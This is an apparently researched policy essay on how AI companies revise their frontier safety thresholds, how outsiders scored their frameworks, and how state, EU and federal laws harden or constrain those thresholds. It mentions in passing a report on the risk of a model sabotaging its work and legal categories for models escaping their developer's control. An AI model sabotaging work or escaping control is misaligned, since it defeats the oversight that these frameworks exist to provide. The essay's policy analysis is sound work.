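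Adding thresholds does not necessarily make a company's duties firmer, however. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of twelve companies, credits Google DeepMind with covering all four of the main risk areas it looked for, but finds that the company's framework relies heavily on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A company can add a threshold in such language and remain free to do very little when a model crosses it.

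### Lower protection without an edit

A company can also lower its protection under a clause already in its framework. Marginal-risk clauses let a company take into account the danger that other companies' models already pose, so if a competitor weakens its safeguards, the company may weaken its own.

In an invented example, three developers have equally capable models and two safeguards each. A filter blocks dangerous requests, and a monitoring system catches some of the attacks that get past it. Developer A's filter lets through 10 attacks in 500 and its monitoring misses half of those, so 5 succeed. Developer B's weaker filter lets through 50 in 500, but its monitoring misses only a tenth of those. Developer C's filter lets through 20 in 500 and its monitoring misses a quarter of those. In every case, 5 attacks in 500 succeed.

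Each framework lets its company weaken any safeguard to match a competitor's. Company A's customers complain that its filter blocks legitimate research, so A weakens it to match B's. B finds its monitoring expensive and cuts it back to match A's. C then weakens both its filter and its monitoring to match B's.

| Step | Successful attacks per 100 on A | On B | On C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
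| A matches B's filter | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B matches A's monitoring | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| C matches B on both | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Five times as many attacks now succeed, although no company has edited its framework or weakened a safeguard below what a competitor already had. A rule based on overall protection would have stopped A at the first step, because B's model was no easier to misuse than A's. But to apply such a rule, A would need to know how well B's monitoring works, and companies seldom disclose that.

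OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to remain more protective than the other developer. That promise would prevent the sequence in the example if OpenAI could accurately measure how protective the other developer is.

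These conditions, like Anthropic's rule that its board and the Trust must approve such arguments, make it visible when a company decides to relax its standards, but each applies to only one company. Stelling and colleagues warn that frameworks measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

The defence of these clauses is that withholding what people can already get prevents little harm. Suppose that, at the end of the example, A alone restores its old filter. Attackers who know about the other models would switch to B or C, where 5 attacks in 100 still succeed. A's filter would refuse more requests from legitimate users and prevent almost no attacks.

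That reasoning is equally sound for A, B and C when each considers only its own choice. But if all three restored their old safeguards together, successful attacks would fall by four-fifths. The defence is most convincing when the alternative is permanent, such as a model whose weights anyone can download. It is much weaker when the alternative is another company's service, because a regulator or an industry agreement could change that service too. It also depends on the other model being as capable, so a free model that fails at the hardest step of making a weapon is a poor reason to release one that succeeds.

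### How outsiders scored the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk, offer a more systematic way to follow such changes. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process.

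On each criterion, a framework scores from zero, if it does not mention the practice, to 100 per cent, if it meets the highest standard. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two others checked the scores for consistency. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic received 26, 21, 41 and 49 per cent in the four areas, an average of about 34 per cent.

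Anthropic received the highest overall score, which is for version 2.2 of its framework and does not reflect the 2026 rewrite. OpenAI received 33 per cent, Google DeepMind 20, and the median company 18. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

The companies scored lowest, between 0 and 10 per cent each, on their processes for discovering risks that nobody has yet listed. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA mentions testing for emerging ones, but none describes a process designed to find them. This limits what any revision can achieve, because a company that tests only for biological threats, cyberattacks and a few other known dangers may keep recalibrating its thresholds for them while a different danger goes unmeasured.

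Stelling and colleagues conclude that some commitments have weakened over time without clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weaker promise unless companies publish changelogs with reasons. They also want companies to state the maximum risk they will accept, which would make later loosening visible. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining this maximum.

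The scores measure what companies have written, so a careful company with a short document can score below a careless one with a detailed document. The scorers check whether a process exists but cannot tell whether it works well. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, considered a wider range of evidence and gave Meta 5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent here. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, although Stelling and colleagues disclose this.

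The criteria reward specific commitments, so a company could lose points for replacing a precise but mistaken threshold with a vaguer, more accurate one. The scores can show that a framework has become less specific, but someone still has to judge whether the old detail was worth keeping.

### Retreat or correction

Several loosening edits, including the insider exclusion and the February 2026 rewrite, came at suspicious times. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed an automated research threshold, and that ruling this out required more subjective judgements than it would like. Fourteen days later, version 3.0 removed the safeguards that crossing the threshold would have made compulsory.

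The narrower research threshold took effect in July 2026, and METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it as of a week later. Stelling and colleagues report a similar case at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. Grok 4, released in July 2025, had exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds. The draft was not binding, and xAI may have had other reasons to remove the thresholds, but the critics would predict this order of events.

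The companies' reply is most convincing for the earliest thresholds. Keeping the 2023 self-replication threshold or the sixfold buffer would have made the policy look stricter without improving its tests.

The companies have also taken precautions that their written policies did not require. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the research threshold but still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It had promised such reports for all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. In November 2026 it declared the research threshold met, as Zinner describes, although the new, narrower wording had made the threshold harder to reach. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety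 and security could keep up with development.

These examples weaken the charge that companies always move a threshold to avoid admitting that a model has crossed it. They are weaker evidence against the narrower charge that companies relax the duties attached to a threshold when those duties are about to become burdensome. Anthropic admitted in November that a model had crossed the threshold, after it had removed the heaviest consequence of admitting it. Its pause shows that it may still stop voluntarily, but outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy or enforced one.

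The timing of a revision alone doesn't show whether it was made in bad faith or as an honest correction. Staff examine a rule most closely when they have to follow it, so they will find its mistakes just when following it becomes burdensome. Even a company with no commercial motive would probably revise its rules most often when its systems were near a threshold.

The direction of the revisions is better evidence of motive. If early rules were just mistaken, some should have been too lenient, and companies should have tightened those as they became relevant. Suppose a company revises eight duties shortly before they apply, and errors in either direction are equally likely. The chance that all eight revisions loosen the rules is 1 in 256, but the chance that at least six do is about 1 in 7. Only a very lopsided record would therefore be strong evidence that the company was doing more than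 correcting mistakes. Early rules may also have been deliberately cautious, so honest corrections would mostly loosen them. Showing this would require records written before the models existed.

Companies could provide other evidence at modest cost. Dated internal notes would show whether staff had objected to a threshold before a model came close to crossing it. A company could also keep testing models against an old threshold for a year after replacing it, and publish the results for both. If each of the next five models falls on the same side of both thresholds, the revision made little practical difference. If three cross only the old one, outsiders would know which models to examine.

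A year without a catastrophe would prove very little, because even if the looser rule had raised the yearly risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a year would still pass safely 99 per cent of the time. Testing the stated reasons for the revisions would be more informative. For the insider exclusion, Anthropic could ask trusted security testers to act as dishonest employees and try to remove a dummy file the size of a model's weights. If they repeatedly succeeded with ordinary access, the claim that few employees could steal a model would be wrong, and Anthropic would need to reverse the exclusion. For the longer testing interval, reviewers could compare the tests from before and after October 2024. If evaluators had used the extra time to find abilities that the rushed tests missed, the change would look like a correction. If the later tests were no more thorough, the stated reason for the longer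 interval would no longer hold.

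## How company thresholds become law and standards, and who may then change them

Hardening is the process by which a voluntary threshold becomes a legal duty or a formal standard. It can happen in four ways. A legislature can make developers publish their own frameworks and follow them. A regulator can accept a code of practice as evidence that a developer has met a broader duty. A law can cite a technical standard. A statute or contract can require an auditor to check a developer against a written criterion. Once a threshold has hardened, editing it can change what the law requires of a developer, so it matters who may edit it.

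### California enforces the company's own text

California's *SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and sorts companies by training compute and revenue. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about its new models and report critical safety incidents, and large ones must also publish a framework and comply with it.

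The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The statute lets the company set these thresholds, but defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

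This definition has a partly fixed baseline. Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can already find it in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore cannot excuse dangerous answers by citing a competitor's model, as was also the case under Anthropic's first policy.

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Suppose a company's framework requires identity checks before the release of any model with a certain hacking ability. The company drops this requirement on 1 May, releases such a model without the checks on 10 May, and publishes the new framework on 30 May. This meets the deadline, but the statute does not specify which version bound the company on 10 May. Two other duties would not prevent the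 change but would make it hard to hide. The company must publish, on the day of release, a summary of the steps it has taken to fulfil its framework, and it may not make materially misleading statements about its compliance.

No official has to approve a revision or find the justification convincing. If a company breaks its own framework, only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company that has to publish a framework.

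Anthropic notes that its own policy and California's SB 53 define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns harm on the scale of COVID-19, whereas a weapon that killed 60 people would meet California's definition. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons might cover such an attack. A doubling in the pace of AI research would cross another of Anthropic's thresholds but is not on California's list of harms. A company can write one framework that covers both definitions, or keep a legal document alongside its voluntary policy. If it keeps two documents, readers of a revision need to know which one it changes, because only one may be enforceable.

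### The yearly review of California's definitions

By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department cannot change the definitions itself. Its review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk or the capability thresholds in companies' frameworks.

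The statute is clearer than the EU's AI Act about which way a compute threshold should move. The department must aim for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so it will probably recommend raising the 10²⁶ threshold as training runs grow. However, the Legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law.

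The department also has to consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three favour compute and revenue over measured capability, even if capability is a better guide to danger. The department must also align its recommendation with any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes, so a new federal definition could lead California to change its threshold.

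### New York adds an agency and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's law. The amendments replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

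The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its 30-day rule. But California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. An attorney general could use the words "in detail" to challenge a framework that has almost no content.

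New York also gives an office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, the power to make rules that implement the law and to require further reports. Large developers pay for the office. The office could make companies disclose how they test for a threshold, but the bill does not expressly let it change the 10²⁶ figure or write its own capability thresholds. It can only recommend changes to the statute.

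The governor of Illinois signed the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to do so on its premises and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also request the report, but the company may redact their copy.

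The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois approach to securities law, because the state requires disclosure and does not judge whether a model is good or bad. If a company's framework sets its threshold at 20 successes in 40 practice intrusions, an auditor can find that a model succeeded in 22 and the company did nothing, but cannot rule that 20 was the wrong threshold. If the company raised the threshold to 30 and published a reason, the auditor would check the next model against 30.

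| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developers must publish and follow a framework | From January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| First official recommendations on updating the law | Due by January 2027 | Due from January 2028 | Due by January 2029 |
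| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Audits have been politically difficult partly because few auditors exist. A California Assembly committee's analysis of an earlier version of SB 53 describes yearly audits that would have started only in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require them. New York also dropped audits from the final text of its law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

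A private contract can also limit a developer's freedom to change its safeguards. For example, a hospital could buy access to a model on condition that the developer keeps the safeguards in a named version of its framework. The developer would then need the hospital's consent to weaken them for that customer. A federal contract could also release a developer from a duty imposed by California's SB 53, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal agency's contract with a frontier developer.

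### Risk tiers under the European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act does not list the thresholds providers should use to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Until a European standard is available, providers may rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that do not sign it, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must show compliance another way.

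In its safety and security chapter, the Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the signatory sets measurable tiers based on what models can do, including a required tier beyond its current model. It may also use other measures, such as a model's tendency to deceive or an estimate of the risk. It must explain at which tiers the risk is acceptable, leave a safety margin, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead.

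Signatories reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. They must send the unredacted text of each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days of confirming it.

In both California and the EU, the company writes the threshold, but the EU's AI Office sees the complete text within days and can ask whether the tiers are appropriate. If a company defined only one tier for cyberattacks, at which a model can shut down a national power grid without help, that tier would appear to meet the Code because it is measurable and no model has reached it. But a model could become very useful to criminals long before reaching it. The AI Office could object that a single tier set that high manages the risk poorly, whereas an Illinois auditor would mainly check whether the company had followed its framework.

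The Code is only partly independent of companies. A signatory that dislikes a later version can withdraw and try to show compliance by other means, although it would then have to persuade the Commission without relying on the Code.

### Standards that do not yet contain the thresholds

A technical standard would have more legal weight than the Code. Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to have met the duties the standard covers. The Commission would then have to show why following the standard was not enough.

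As of December 2026, no European or international standard appears to have set capability thresholds for dual-use models. CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies for this work, have concentrated on high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including who is responsible and how it reviews its own performance. A company could be certified under it without setting a threshold for how much help its models may give with a pathogen.

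All three American state statutes already require large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks, so this requirement would cover such a standard if one is issued. However, a company could give the explanation while adopting very little of the standard.

### Citing one version or the latest

Legislators who take a threshold from an outside document must choose between a fixed reference, which cites one dated edition, and a moving reference, which cites whatever edition is current. A fixed reference makes the law's requirements clear, but the edition becomes outdated. The law stays current with a moving reference, but whoever writes the document can then change the law without a legislative vote.

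The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, borrowed Anthropic's safety levels for a policy proposal in 2023. Anthropic later redefined the levels. If a legislature had tied legal duties to Anthropic's policy of September 2023, the law would still use the self-replication trigger that Anthropic has since abandoned and have no tests for the fourth level.

A law that cited the latest version would have avoided those problems, but in February 2026 it would have lost the requirement to stop when safeguards were not ready. One company's edit would have changed the legal duties of all its competitors. The public would have had good reason to object to looser rules, as would OpenAI and Google if an edit had made the rules stricter.

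Public authorities can keep some control over changes to standards. In the EU, each edition of a harmonised standard takes legal effect only after the Commission publishes a reference to it. American federal agencies that incorporate an outside document into a regulation must name the edition, and later editions do not apply until the agency approves them. Both methods make a public body responsible for the change, but they also delay it, and in the meantime companies may have to use a test whose answers have leaked.

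The Illinois law handles federal rules more flexibly. The state's emergency management agency can designate a federal law or guidance document that is at least as strict as the state law on incident reporting and audits and has equivalent protections against catastrophic risk. A developer may then follow the federal rules instead of the state's. If those rules later fall below that standard, the agency must update its guidance. This is a better design than citing either a single version or the latest one, because the law follows changes in federal policy only while that policy stays strong enough. Its weakness is that someone at the agency has to notice when the federal rules have become too weak.

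A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer meet some of the bill's requirements by agreeing to be bound by safety rules adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. An EU revision of those rules could then change the developer's obligations in Illinois without any Illinois official having considered it.

### Classification without a published threshold

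In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model without having published a threshold for such a decision. Calls for shared criteria followed. Without a published threshold, officials can act quickly and use secret intelligence about attackers that a public rule could not contain. But other developers cannot tell which abilities would lead to the same treatment, and nobody outside the government can check whether officials apply the same standard to two similar models. Officials also have no text to revise, so they can loosen or tighten a criterion without having to give a reason.

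Three months later, on 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. In *United States*, a lawyer's overview of the new rules, Tam counts it among the administration's voluntary safeguards.

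*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That is a year before the Illinois requirement begins. Agreeing on what the auditors should check is harder than hiring them. Unless the companies and the government adopt a common criterion, each auditor will probably use the client's own framework, and two companies with very different thresholds could both pass.

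### The bills of November 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft of a broader federal law in June. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that it would have required licensed auditors to check large developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A 30-day violation could therefore bring penalties of up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million in California if the attorney general could prove only one violation. The audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

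Part of that draft became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July with Trahan among the original co-sponsors. The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that the bill would have moved the matters covered by the California, New York and Illinois laws to the federal level.

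Trahan released a revised text in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it makes federal law a minimum that states may exceed and adds a category for catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe disclosure and audit duties for that risk and note that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

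By early December, two Democrats and a Republican in the House had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that evaluates advanced models and can block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A small change in the regulator's criteria could then stop a product, so the power to revise them would matter a great deal.

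Anthropic has drafted a bill with a much narrower blocking power. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and the draft's best feature is that this judge is independent of both the company and the department. But the government would have no grounds to block anything just because a company doubled the pace of its AI research, as Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had done or soon would do. Under Trahan's text, that acceleration would at least bring extra disclosure and audits.

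At the same time, on 18 November, California published recommendations for new legislation that include safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). Hashim and colleagues single out emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A monitor who works there all year could see a threshold change on the day staff proposed it, whereas a yearly auditor might learn of it months later.

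None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The federal bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in January, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, which improves the prospects of stricter rules, but the president has opposed binding limits on AI and could veto them.

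### Whether legal force makes thresholds vaguer

Laws that punish companies for breaking their own frameworks give companies a reason to promise less. Suppose tests show that 12 of 500 attacks get past the safeguards at each of two companies. One company's framework said that no more than 5 would succeed, so the company has plainly broken it. The other company promised only "appropriate" protection, so the attorney general would have to prove that 12 was too many. After one penalty, the first company's lawyers would probably advise it to replace its numerical limit with a similarly vague promise.

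There is little evidence that this has happened. xAI dropped the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework a month before California's governor signed SB 53, and may have done so in anticipation of the law. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite came eight weeks after the law took effect, but Karnofsky had been pushing for it since before California passed the law. Still, the new format also gives the attorney general less to enforce, because a company can hardly violate a recommendation addressed to the whole industry.

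However, Anthropic's later wordings for automated research are more precise than its February 2026 wording, and it wrote them while SB 53 was in force. A fair test would reapply the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used in 2025 to the same twelve companies' current frameworks. If the companies that became subject to the state laws had grown vaguer while the others had not, that would be real support for the worry.

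Legislators can reduce the incentive to write vague thresholds by setting a minimum level of detail, for example by requiring each framework to name the test, the score that counts as a crossing and the safeguards that follow. The European Code's demand for measurable tiers and New York's words "in detail" partly do this. Penalising vagueness would reduce the legal disadvantage of a precise threshold, but a company could still choose one that no model was likely to reach.

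### Who should hold the power to revise

| Who revises | Speed | Expertise | Independence from developers | Accountability to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Weeks or months | Best on their own models, weaker on attackers | None | Weak unless a law enforces the framework |
| Legislatures | Weeks if members agree, often years | Limited, mostly borrowed | Good, apart from lobbying | Strongest |
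| Agencies | Usually months | Depends on staff and access to models | Good if funding is secure | Through elected officials and the courts |
| Standards bodies | Often years | Broad | Mixed, because companies send many of the experts | Weak |
| Auditors | At each audit | Potentially strong, but few exist | Partial, because the developer pays | Weak without licensing or publication |

Developers are best placed to revise thresholds quickly and knowledgeably. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in under three years, and its staff saw problems with the tests before anyone else could. But they also had the most to gain from the outcome. A company should be able to propose a revision and tighten its own safeguards immediately, but it should not be able to loosen a binding threshold alone, because the threshold would then no longer constrain it.

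Legislatures can act quickly. The Illinois bill had stalled in April 2025, but both chambers passed it within 18 days after its sponsor filed a new amendment on 11 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The House vote was 110 to 0. However, the duty to publish a framework will not begin until almost 18 months after the governor's signature. Lawmakers are better suited to decide what level of harm the public should tolerate than to choose how many practice intrusions indicate danger.

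Standards bodies can gather experts from many companies and countries and agree on test methods that make results comparable, but they are too slow to decide whether a model released last month is dangerous. Auditors can react to a particular model, but an auditor who could both write the threshold and judge compliance with it would have too much power over a client, and a client that could choose its auditor would look for a lenient one. Auditors are more useful in an advisory role, in which they must publish their opinion of a proposed change.

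An agency is best placed to make the final decision on changing a threshold, provided it has technical staff, access to unreleased models and a budget that developers cannot threaten. The legislature would set how much harm to tolerate, the developer would propose a new threshold with supporting evidence, and an independent evaluator would comment publicly. The old threshold would stay in force until the agency decided. Agencies can give in to political pressure or fail to act, so the law should let courts enforce a deadline.

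An agency could tighten a threshold immediately and hear objections afterwards, but wait 60 days before loosening one. A mistaken tightening might cost a company two months of sales, while a mistaken loosening could let a developer publish a model's weights, which no later revision could recall. A cautious agency could still hold up useful medical or security work for a long time, so the company should be able to appeal to a court on the evidence.

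None of the three state laws gives an agency this authority over capability thresholds. New York's office comes closest because it could require companies to disclose more about how they set those thresholds, but the state's law does not take effect until January 2027.
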